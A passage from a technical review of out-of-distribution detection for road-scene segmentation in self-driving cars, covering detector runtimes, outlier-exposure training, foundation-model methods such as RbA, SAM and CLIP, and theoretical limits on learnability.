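DOoD replaces the reconstruction with a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to remove artificial noise from training examples, and so learn which direction to move a noisy example to make it more typical of the training data. DOoD computes its per-pixel OOD score from this denoising step, so it does not need to reconstruct the scene and compare the result with the original image.

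### What the detectors cost in computing time

A detector in a car has to keep up with the camera. The Cityscapes camera records 17 frames a second, which leaves 59 milliseconds to process each frame. Jung and colleagues timed several detectors on frames of 2048 by 1024 pixels, using a high-end consumer graphics card.

| Computation | Time per frame |
|---|---|
| Segmentation network alone | 60.5 ms |
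| With standardized maximum logit | 61.4 ms |
| With border suppression and smoothing as well | 75.0 ms |
| SynthCP, a resynthesis method | 146.9 ms |

Standardizing the logits adds less than a millisecond, because the network has already computed them. Border suppression accounts for most of the remaining 14 milliseconds. SynthCP takes about 2.4 times as long as the segmentation network alone. Shoeb and colleagues explain that methods of this kind are slow because they have to predict the labels, generate an image and compare the two, and each step depends on the one before it.

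MC dropout and ensembles multiply the computation needed for each image. Ten full passes at 60.5 milliseconds each would take about 0.6 seconds on the same card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 8 metres. Running the passes in parallel would be faster but require more hardware. MC dropout can save some time by repeating only the layers after the first dropout step.

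## Detecting unknown regions with stand-in outliers and pretrained models

Scores such as the maximum logit detect unknown objects only as a by-product of learning the known classes. Many researchers think a detector needs more, so some train it on stand-in outliers, and others give it features from models pretrained on far more varied images than a driving dataset contains.

Stand-in outliers and pretrained models are both meant to supply information that street scenes lack. A detector has to decide whether a pixel belongs to a known class, but street scenes provide examples of only the known classes, so an odd-looking truck and a crate may both look merely rare. Examples of other objects give the detector something to compare the crate with. These examples don't have to include crates if unknown objects share enough features, such as a closed outline and a texture that differs from the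 surrounding asphalt.

### Pasting objects into street scenes

Most stand-in outliers come from COCO and ADE20K, two large collections of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. Developers pick images whose objects don't belong to any Cityscapes class, cut an object out along its outline and paste it at random into a Cityscapes image. The outline shows exactly which pixels are outliers, so no one has to label the new image.

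PEBAL, a detector from 2022, draws 300 new images from a pool of 40,000 COCO images for each pass through the training data. *RbA* draws 300 images only once and pastes from them with a probability of 10%.

Training then adds a term to the loss for the pasted pixels. Entropy maximization pushes the class probabilities there towards an even spread. If a network labels a pasted sofa "road" with 98% probability and divides the rest evenly among the other 18 classes, the entropy is 0.16. The added term decreases as the entropy rises towards its maximum of 2.94.

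*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) summarises how other methods use the pasted pixels. PEBAL adds an option to abstain from choosing a class and trains the network to give outliers high energy. DenseHybrid combines the softmax output with an estimate of how probable the input is, and trains both on outliers. RPL trains an extra module to capture how outliers deviate from ordinary features, and leaves the segmentation network unchanged.

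### Regions that every class rejects

All of these losses were designed for networks that classify pixels one at a time, which tend to produce speckled score maps. Mask2Former, the network that proposes 100 candidate regions, offers another way to score a pixel. Each region comes from a query, a learned vector that the network refines for each image. Query $n$ produces a mask $M_n(x)$, which is a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel $x$, and a probability $P_{n,k}$ for every known class $k$. The network multiplies the two and adds up the results:

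$$L_k(x) = \sum_{n} P_{n,k}\, M_n(x)$$

$L_k(x)$ works like a vote total for class $k$ at that pixel. RbA reports that each query comes to specialise in one class. With only the query for a given class left active, the network still segmented most Cityscapes classes about as well as before, although it did worse on rare ones such as trains and buses. The network therefore behaves roughly like 19 separate yes-or-no classifiers, and all 19 can give a pixel a low vote at once. In a softmax over the classes at each pixel, any probability that some classes lose must go to others.

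RbA, short for "rejected by all", treats a pixel as unknown to the extent that no class claims it. If the known classes exclude one another, the probability of "none of these" is one minus the sum of their probabilities. Dropping the constant gives the score

$$\mathrm{RbA}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tanh\big(L_k(x)\big),$$

where tanh maps each positive vote into the range from 0 to 1. The table works through four pixels in a network with three classes. The votes are invented, but they follow patterns that the researchers found by clustering real ones.

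| Pixel | Votes for road, car, building | Maximum-logit score | RbA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a car | 0.01, 0.96, 0.01 | −0.96 | −0.76 |
| Border of car and road | 0.48, 0.48, 0.01 | −0.48 | −0.90 |
| Blurred background | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Crate | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The maximum logit scores for the border and the background are much less familiar than the car's, and a threshold of −0.3 would flag the background along with the crate. Adding the votes gives the three familiar pixels similar scores and leaves the crate's score far from theirs. This deals with the false alarms at borders that Jung and colleagues had to remove by smoothing.

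The sum can also make an unknown object look familiar. If an object vaguely resembles all 19 classes and gets a vote of only 0.04 for each, its RbA score is −0.76, the same as the inside of the car.

RbA works without stand-in outliers, but the researchers also fine-tuned it on them. For each pasted pixel they added the loss

$$\Big(\max\big(0,\ \alpha - \mathrm{RbA}(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 5$. Since the RbA score is never above zero, the loss keeps pushing the votes down until no class claims the pixel. In their tests, this worked better than training towards an even spread of probabilities, the aim of entropy maximization. AUPRC was 85.4% against 79.9% on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs of animals, debris and other unexpected objects near vehicles.

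Fine-tuning also helped on the hidden test images of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The benchmark has an anomaly track, with unknown objects of all sizes in varied surroundings, and an obstacle track, with mostly small objects on the road. AUPRC rose from 86.1% to 90.9% on the anomaly track and from 87.8% to 91.8% on the obstacle track, where FPR95 fell from 3.3% to 0.5%. These gains came from just 300 COCO images, which is good evidence that stand-in outliers don't have to cover everything a car might meet.

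How much they help depends on the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. The researchers repeated the experiment with five backbones.

| Backbone | RoadAnomaly AUPRC without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet38 | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| ResNet101 | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| MViT | 57.2% | 73.1% |
| Mix Transformer | 65.7% | 78.1% |
| Swin-B | 78.5% | 85.4% |

Outliers added 30 points with the weakest backbone and 7 with the strongest. Without outliers, replacing WideResNet38 with Swin-B added 57 points. On this dataset, better features helped more than outliers did, which supports the view that researchers should focus on improving features.

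**Mask2Anomaly and UNO.** *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) also builds on Mask2Former but scores each pixel as one minus its highest vote, $1 - \max_k L_k(x)$. In its experiments, this score did poorly on an unmodified Mask2Former, whereas RbA reports good results from the maximum logit on the same architecture. The backbone may explain the difference, since Mask2Anomaly uses a ResNet and RbA's scores with a ResNet were also low.

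Rai and colleagues traced part of the problem to how Mask2Former refines its queries. Each query attends only to the pixels inside its current mask, so an unknown object in the background may get no attention from any query. They therefore made three changes:

- Each query also attends to the pixels outside its mask, through a separate attention term.
- A contrastive loss on pasted objects pushes the scores of known and unknown pixels apart by at least a set margin.
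- After scoring, the detector sets the score to zero wherever the network has labelled a pixel as background, such as sky or vegetation. The road is exempt.

They report that their detector cut the false-positive rate by more than half on average compared with the best earlier methods. Setting scores to zero removes many false alarms, but it must also make the detector miss any unknown object the network has labelled as vegetation, such as a deer at the edge of a wood.

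UNO, another detector trained on outliers, adds a negative class to the known ones. It combines the probability of that class with the network's uncertainty about the known classes.

### The cost to ordinary accuracy

Training on outliers changes weights that the network also uses for familiar objects. If a pasted sofa has the texture of a car seat, lowering all the class scores on the sofa may also lower them on real cars. This may explain the drops in mIoU that Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk measured.

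RbA compared three methods by fine-tuning the same Mask2Former network with each. The top row gives the results before fine-tuning, with the maximum logit as the score. The last two columns report AUPRC.

| Method | mIoU on known classes | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, no outliers | 82.25% | 77.3% | 58.5% |
| PEBAL | 75.32% | 79.0% | 62.7% |
| DenseHybrid | 80.27% | 78.6% | 36.9% |
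| RbA | 82.20% | 85.4% | 70.8% |

PEBAL improved detection by 2 to 4 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 7. DenseHybrid lowered accuracy by 2 points and made detection much worse on Lost & Found. RbA barely reduced accuracy, probably because it fine-tunes only 0.21% of the network's parameters and keeps the standard losses on familiar pixels. RbA's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt the other two methods to an architecture those methods weren't designed for, so the results may understate how well both perform. Still, the comparison shows that the drop in accuracy is avoidable. RPL also avoids it, by leaving the network that labels familiar objects unchanged.

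### Whether trained-on objects are still unknown

Critics argue that an object is no longer unknown once a network has been trained on it. COCO's classes include cows, sheep and elephants, and animals are among the unexpected objects in RoadAnomaly. Part of a high score may therefore come from recognising kinds of object that appeared in training. Separate results for test objects with no counterpart in COCO would show how much.

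Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, reply that the stand-in outliers don't have to match the real unknowns. A new obstacle only has to be more like the stand-ins than like empty road. Their detector makes this comparison explicitly by dividing two densities:

$$LR(x) = \frac{p_{\text{obstacle}}(x)}{p_{\text{free}}(x)}$$

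Here $x$ is the feature vector of an image region, $p_{\text{free}}$ is the density of such vectors on drivable road, and $p_{\text{obstacle}}$ is their density on a reference set of obstacles.

Suppose a patch of cobblestones and a box both have a density of 0.001 under $p_{\text{free}}$ because they are rare among the road samples. A detector that used only this density could not tell them apart. If $p_{\text{obstacle}}$ is 0.00001 for the cobblestones and 0.02 for the box, the ratios $p_{\text{obstacle}}/p_{\text{free}}$ are 0.01 and 20, and only the box triggers an alarm. The Neyman–Pearson result behind PixOOD also applies here, with the same condition on the densities.

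The regions come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta trained on more than a billion masks from 11 million images. SAM outlines objects without naming them. The detector works in four steps:

1. Place a grid of points over the image and have SAM outline a region around each.
2. Discard duplicates, poor masks and regions outside the area of interest.
3. Take a vector of 2,048 features for each remaining region from inside SAM's mask decoder.
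4. Compare the vector with 10,000 stored vectors from free road and 10,000 from obstacles, and flag the region if it fits the obstacles better.

The researchers tried Gaussian mixtures, normalizing flows and nearest neighbours for the comparison, and nearest neighbours worked best. They report higher component-level scores than all earlier methods on two sets of road obstacles. UEM, an earlier detector trained on outliers, instead applies a likelihood ratio to single pixels, using DINOv2 features. In an example from Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, thresholding UEM's scores either breaks an obstacle into fragments or adds false alarms elsewhere.

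The method flags every region with a ratio above 1, which amounts to a fixed threshold, although the researchers present it as needing none. This threshold is cautious because, if one region in a thousand is an obstacle, a region with a ratio of exactly 1 has only a 0.1% chance of being one. The researchers accept the extra false alarms because they consider a missed obstacle worse.

The results support their reply less than they appear to. The reference obstacles were real ones that a test vehicle had recorded on city streets and motorways, so they probably resembled the test objects much more than a sofa from COCO would. The argument is also weakest for the strangest objects, because if a region resembles neither reference set, both densities are close to zero and their ratio could be high or low.

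### Pretrained models without outlier training

Several recent detectors use rules to combine the outputs of large pretrained models, without stand-in outliers or further training. Someone still has to choose the rules, usually by looking at results on unusual objects.

**Clustering features.** *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple method using InternImage, a large convolutional network, with a decoder already trained on Cityscapes. K-means clustering sorts each image's features into five groups, on the assumption that most street scenes contain four or five kinds of thing. If more than 30% of the pixels in a group have a maximum logit below 1.5, the detector flags the entire group.

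On RoadAnomaly, the method reached an AUPRC of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%. The larger model helped, since a version of InternImage half the size reached an AUPRC of only 37.3%. The researchers describe the results as promising but not near the state of the art. Flagging whole clusters suits large objects, which the method found consistently with different numbers of clusters. A small crate is unlikely to get its own cluster when there are only five. The settings also don't transfer automatically, since the researchers used six clusters and changed both thresholds for a second dataset.

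Yan and Elger build on Maskomaly, a detector that finds unknown regions using the masks of a trained Mask2Former. Maskomaly lowers the anomaly score wherever a query confidently predicts a known class and raises it wherever any of four selected queries responds. Its developers chose those four because they had responded to unusual objects.

Yan and Elger also check the road surface. They noticed that query number 20 consistently covers the road, so they trace the outline of its mask, fill it in, and treat any gap in the original mask as a candidate obstacle. This finds a box in the middle of the lane, but it may miss an object at the kerb that only dents the outline.

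Gaps also appear where there are ordinary cars and pedestrians, so the detector passes each gap to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to judge how well a picture matches a phrase. The detector compares the gap with 19 phrases, one for each Cityscapes class. If the best match has a probability above 80%, the detector treats the gap as familiar. Otherwise, it assigns the gap a score of 0.99.

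On the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AUPRC rose from 17.2% for Maskomaly to 67.4%. However, CLIP computes its probabilities with a softmax over the phrases, so with only 19 phrases it must still match a crate to something on the list. When Yan and Elger added general phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road", AUPRC rose to 75.0%, higher than for any of the methods they compared, including those trained on outliers.

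The gain was much smaller on RoadAnomaly, where AUPRC rose from 73.2% to 75.6%, and on the anomaly track AUPRC fell by about a point. The SegmentMeIfYouCan scores are also weak evidence, because they come from validation sets of 10 and 30 images. The query numbers apply only to one trained network. Another training run would probably give the road a different query, and someone would have to find it and the four anomaly queries again.

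Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use SAM 2, a later version of SAM, to find the road without a driving network. They prompt it for the road, reasoning that no prompt can describe an unknown object. SAM 2 gives each pixel a logit $\ell$ for belonging to the road, and the OOD score is $1-\sigma(\ell)$, where $\sigma(\ell)=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. A logit of 5 gives a score of 0.007, and a logit of −5 gives 0.993.

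The result depends heavily on how the prompt describes the road. The researchers compared three prompts on Lost & Found and on SOS, a set of 20 obstacle videos.

| Prompt | AUPRC on SOS | AUPRC on Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|
| One point on the road | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Three points on the road, two points above it | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| The same five points and a box around the lower 70% of the image | 93.3% | 71.1% |

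The points sit at fixed positions that assume a forward-facing camera. Obstacles close to the car are the most urgent to detect, but Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that one can fall on a road point, in which case the prompt to SAM 2 labels the obstacle as road.

Manhole covers and lane markings differ from asphalt in appearance but not in height. The detector therefore estimates depth from the single image with another pretrained model, Depth Anything V2. It compares the median depth of each suspicious region with that of the ring of road around it, and drops the region if the two are almost equal. This raised the component F1 on SOS from 23.0% to 33.7%, but on Lost & Found only from 48.9% to 49.6%.

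The hidden test images are a better guide than the two datasets on which the researchers compared prompts. On the obstacle track, the detector reached an AUPRC of 51.3%, compared with 15.7% for maximum softmax probability and 87.8% for RbA without outliers. On the anomaly track, it scored 14.6%, lower than maximum softmax probability. The researchers point out that many anomalies in that track are not on the road, and they designed the method only for the road. It gives a high score to anything that isn't road, including both houses and crates.

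### Adding pretrained models to detectors trained on outliers

Pretrained models can also be combined with outlier training. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, extend Mask2Anomaly with CLIP to reduce false alarms on sky, trees and other backgrounds that are familiar but vary in appearance. Their detector, VL-Anomaly, learns a short text prompt for each known class and trains an extra module that brings the image features close to CLIP's representation of the matching prompt. It then combines three measures of how well class $k$ fits:

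$$s = 1 - \max_k \left(0.7\, S^{(k)}_{\text{conf}} + 0.2\, S^{(k)}_{\text{text}} + 0.1\, S^{(k)}_{\text{img}}\right)$$

$S_{\text{conf}}$ is the segmentation network's confidence, $S_{\text{text}}$ is the similarity between the pixel's features and the class prompt, and $S_{\text{img}}$ is the similarity between the whole image and the prompt. Because $S_{\text{img}}$ is the same for every pixel, it can indicate that a scene contains trees but not where they are.

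On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, VL-Anomaly raised AUPRC to 69.5%, from 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly, but FPR95 worsened from 4.4% to 8.4%. One measure can improve while the other worsens because AUPRC depends mostly on the highest-scoring pixels, whereas FPR95 depends on the hardest few per cent of the unknown pixels. VL-Anomaly ranks clear cases better but produces more false alarms when it has to catch nearly all unknown pixels, which is a poor trade-off for a system that must not miss obstacles. Both measures improved on the anomaly track and became slightly worse on the obstacle track. He and colleagues chose the three weights by hand using several datasets, which they name as a limitation.

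*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses two thresholds per image, because a single one may be too low for the background and too high for parts of an unknown object. It marks where unknown objects might be with Grounding DINO, a pretrained detector that draws boxes around objects in response to text. A small network then sets one threshold inside the boxes and another outside, and applies them to the score map of an existing detector such as RbA or RPL. The existing detector stays fixed, while the rest is trained on synthetic images.

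With RbA's scores, OoDDINO raised component F1 on the obstacle track from 60.9% to 89.9% and AUPRC on RoadAnomaly from 85.4% to 95.2%. On the anomaly track, FPR95 improved from 11.6% to 7.7%, but AUPRC worsened from 90.9% to 85.6%.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues also tested what the pretrained box detector contributes by itself. They took RPL's scores and treated every pixel outside Grounding DINO's boxes as normal. On RoadAnomaly, AUPRC fell from 71.6% to 63.3% and FPR95 rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, because this discarded any object without a box. Learning separate thresholds raised AUPRC to 76.6%, since pixels outside a box could now be flagged if their scores were high enough. Training Grounding DINO with the segmentation network's uncertainty as an extra input, together with the separate thresholds, raised AUPRC to 87.1%.

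## The case that unknown inputs cannot be detected reliably without assumptions

A detector accepts some inputs and flags the rest. To keep false alarms low, it has to accept nearly all inputs that resemble the training data. If every unknown input falls among the inputs it accepts, the detector catches none of them. This can happen to any detector that accepts some inputs.

A device that flags 5% of inputs at random catches 5% of unknown objects of any kind. A detector with the same false-positive rate catches none of the unknowns that fall in its accepted region. In the worst case, therefore, no detector with that rate can beat random flagging. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, report a concurrent result that no test can distinguish known data from an unspecified outlier distribution better than chance.

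The argument shows that a promise to catch 95% of unknown objects cannot hold for all unknowns, so any such promise has to be limited to specified unknowns. It doesn't show that any particular kind of object, such as a sofa, escapes every detector, because the unknown inputs are chosen after the detector is fixed. It also allows absurd cases, such as an "unknown" distribution of ordinary street photographs, for which nobody would want an alarm.

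### What makes detection learnable

One might hope that enough training images would rule out the bad cases. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this is true. In their framework, a domain is a distribution of known inputs paired with a distribution of unknown ones. The learner may know which domains are possible, but its training examples come only from the known half of one of them. Let $\alpha$ be the share of unknown inputs at test time. The risk of a classifier $h$ that can also answer "unknown" is

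$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are its average losses on known and unknown inputs.

Let $\mathcal H$ be the family of classifiers from which an algorithm $A$ can choose, such as all networks of a certain size, and let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

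$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big(R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R^{\alpha}(h)\Big) \le \epsilon(n)$$

for a sequence $\epsilon(n)$ that falls to zero as $n$ grows. The same sequence has to work for every possible domain and, because nobody knows $\alpha$ in advance, for every $\alpha$.

Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires the following equality:

$$\inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_{h\in\mathcal H} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

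The right-hand side combines the best result on known inputs alone with the best result on unknown inputs alone. With a single known class, a classifier can achieve the first by accepting every input, or the second by flagging every input. The two sides are equal only if one classifier can come arbitrarily close to both results at once.

This condition fails when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose each input is a single number, with known inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unknown inputs spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.8. One fifth of each distribution lies between 0.8 and 1. If 10% of test inputs are unknown, accepting inputs in this range adds 0.02 to the risk and flagging them adds 0.18. If 90% are unknown, the two figures are reversed. The training data look the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot learn which choice is right, however much data it has. The same problem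 arises on a road when a dark smudge in the distance could be a cyclist or a deer.

It follows that detection is not learnable when every domain is possible, except for trivial families that offer only one way of separating known from unknown. Fang and colleagues then ruled out overlap by requiring that no input can be both known and unknown. Detection is still not learnable if the family $\mathcal H$ has these properties:

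- For every input, at least one classifier in the family flags it.
- There is no limit to how many inputs a classifier in the family can accept.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination.

Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension, which is enough to guarantee learning in ordinary classification but not in out-of-distribution detection. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for detectors judged by AUROC.

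Learnability returns under stronger assumptions, and they give several sets of them:

- There are finitely many possible inputs, known and unknown inputs do not overlap, and the family of classifiers is rich enough. For standard ReLU networks, including those with a softmax or energy score, finiteness is necessary when the only other assumption is that there is no overlap.
- There are finitely many possible distributions of known inputs. For each one, a single classifier is nearly optimal both on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution that could accompany them.
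- Neither kind of input can pile up in a tiny region, and some classifier of limited complexity makes no errors.
- Unknown inputs always lie at least a distance $\tau$ from known ones, within a bounded space. A nearest-neighbour detector then approaches the best possible risk.

Digital images technically meet the finiteness condition. A Cityscapes frame has about 6.3 million values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible frames is finite, though it has about 15 million digits. A detector could memorize its training frames and flag all others, but it would keep raising false alarms until it had seen nearly every frame a street could produce. The second set of assumptions comes close to assuming that a good detector exists. The distance assumption is the most useful of the four, but it excludes unknown objects that closely resemble known ones. Fang and colleagues leave that case open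 and conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. Their theory also leaves out detectors trained on stand-in outliers.

### When the amount of data may vary

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic because it relies on uniform learnability, which demands too much. Uniform learnability requires a number of examples that is enough for every domain and can be calculated from the desired error and confidence alone. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm always stops eventually and reaches the desired error with the desired confidence, but the number of examples may depend on the domain. For example, a supplier might be unable to promise that 10,000 images will be enough for every city, but still have a procedure that stops once it has enough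 images for the city where it is used.

The table shows which assumptions are enough for each kind of learnability.

| Assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than $\tau$ apart | Yes | Only if the known inputs also lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and at least one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | Only if the known inputs also lie in a region of limited size |
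| They do not overlap, and the known inputs fill a convex region | No | No |
| The same, and the known inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

The distinction changes three results from negative to positive: those for separated inputs and for smooth densities, both without a size limit, and the one for convex regions with a density.

The top row shows that the distinction doesn't help if the only assumption is that known and unknown inputs do not overlap. This strengthens Fang and colleagues' result because it does not restrict the family of classifiers. Any finite sample fits infinitely many domains, and an algorithm that avoids accepting anything that might be unknown in one of them flags too many known inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can have an expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every domain. If 10% of test inputs are unknown, that bound is 9%, while a detector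 that never raises an alarm has a risk of 10%.

They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever some classifier in the family makes no errors. The counterexample uses detectors that each flag exactly one number between 0 and 1 and accept all the others, a family with a VC dimension of 1. If the unknown is a single number, a finite sample of the other numbers doesn't reveal which one it is.

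When known and unknown inputs are more than $\tau$ apart, a detector can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag everything else. This is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold of $\tau$. It never misses an unknown input, because none can lie that close to a training example, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples are added. However, the developer has to know $\tau$ in advance. For a road detector, that means knowing how similar a crate's features can be to those of asphalt before seeing any crates.

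Assuming a smooth density can replace assuming a fixed distance, and it covers some of the cases Fang and colleagues left open, where known and unknown inputs are close together. If the density of unknown inputs cannot rise abruptly from zero, few of them lie very near a known example, so a detector can safely accept small regions around its training data. If instead the density of known inputs is smooth, it must fall gradually to zero before the unknown inputs begin, so a detector can accept the regions where it is high. In both cases the developer must again know a constant in advance, this time how fast the density can change.

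If the region of known inputs is convex, a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. A detector can then accept the smallest convex region that contains its training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri give an example where this fails because almost all known inputs lie on the edge of a disc. The smallest convex region is then a polygon, and nearly every new known input falls just outside it. Requiring the distribution of known inputs to have a density prevents this, because the edge of a convex region has no area and therefore zero probability.

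Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data have helpful properties like these and because benchmarks contain "average-case" unknowns. They did not test this on images.

### What a classifier's features leave out

The theorems apply to any detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more specifically to detectors built on a classifier trained only on known classes. Such a classifier learns whatever features separate those classes. Scores based on its logits measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, and scores based on its features measure how unusual those features are. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether an input comes from a different distribution.

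The problem appeared in an experiment with a network trained to distinguish cats, airplanes and trucks in CIFAR-10, which was 95% accurate on those classes. When the network was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because nothing in training had required it to tell the two apart. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7% on the dogs, barely better than guessing. If a dog and a cat have the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them.

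To measure how common this is in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared ImageNet with photographs of objects outside those classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and plants and animals from iNaturalist. For each network and each unfamiliar set, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the network's features, then tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from unfamiliar examples that a real detector would not have.

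On the harder datasets, even the oracle confused some familiar images with unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues attribute these errors to indistinguishable features and call them irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is too strong, because the oracle is limited to a flat boundary in feature space. A nearest-neighbour detector can have a curved boundary and might separate some of the images that the oracle cannot.

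A detector can also fail when its features contain the necessary information, because most of them are irrelevant to the difference between known and unknown objects. Suppose a network has 384 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unknown object differs from known ones by 3 in a single feature. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a known object averages 384, with a standard deviation of about 28. The unknown object adds only 9 to that average, which is small compared with the standard deviation. If the detector used only 32 features, including the relevant one, the average would be 32 and the standard deviation 8, so the same difference of 9 would be easier to detect.

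Li and colleagues measured this loss with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

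A real detector could not select components this way, because the choice depends on the unfamiliar images. The best components for one set of unfamiliar images were also wrong for others. In one transformer, the 32 components selected for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it significantly worse on textures and iNaturalist. The images on which one choice of features fails are ordinary photographs, which brings the abstract argument much closer to practice.

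A network's uncertainty can be a misleading sign that an input is unfamiliar. Detectors based on logits struggled to distinguish familiar photographs showing several known classes from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of only about 60%, because the network was unsure which label to choose. These photographs are the whole-image counterpart of border pixels in segmentation. Networks made the opposite error with unfamiliar pictures of stripes, labelling them about as confidently as familiar images. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average.

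Li and colleagues' image experiments all use whole images, and none involves segmentation. The reasoning about identical features applies equally to pixels, but the error rates may be quite different when the unknown object fills only part of an image, such as a crate on asphalt.

### Whether the usual remedies help

Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies, including epistemic uncertainty, which measures disagreement among plausible sets of weights. They point out that this disagreement shrinks as training data accumulate, although unknown objects do not become rarer. In a three-class experiment with a Bayesian final layer on fixed features, detection got worse as they added familiar examples. The argument is most convincing for a simple final layer like this one, where enough data determine all the weights. In a large network, different sets of weights may agree on all familiar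 images and still disagree elsewhere.

Another remedy is to add a class for everything unknown. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. This fits the claim by Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues that a network can detect a new obstacle as long as it is more like the training examples of the unknown class than like empty road. Obstacles meet this condition more easily on a road, because few of them resemble asphalt as closely as a hamster resembles a porcupine.

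With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, training with stand-in outliers improved detection of most kinds of unfamiliar object. It did not help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so different from natural photographs. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, by noise or blur, for example. A driving system could therefore become better at noticing crates but worse at recognising cars in fog. Measuring mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images would not reveal this drop in accuracy, so RbA's small mIoU losses do not rule it out.

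Larger models trained on more data are better at detecting unfamiliar images. For ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet alone, a maximum-logit threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 85% of ImageNet-OOD images and 57% of texture images. For the largest version of DINOv2, the figures were 45% and 34%. But with DINOv2's features, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and actual detectors did worse.

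### Why high density does not mean familiar

Generative models seem to avoid the problem with classifiers, because they learn how probable an input is instead of how to label it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, a normalizing flow trained on pixel values. They report density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

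| Training images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases the model assigned higher density to the unfamiliar images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged low density would rank the house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10's own test images. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five flows made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all.

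Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by comparing the average log density of the two datasets. Let $p$ be the model's density, and let $\Sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{out}}$ be the covariance matrices of the familiar and unfamiliar images. If both datasets have the same mean $x_0$, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\log p(x) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,\big(\Sigma_{\text{out}}-\Sigma_{\text{in}}\big)\Big).$$

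For the simplified flow that Nalisnick and colleagues analysed, $\log p$ curves downwards around the mean, so images that vary less around that mean have a higher average density. Images of house numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, and the paper describes them as sitting inside CIFAR-10. Greying the images also reduces their variation, and it raised their density as the formula predicts.

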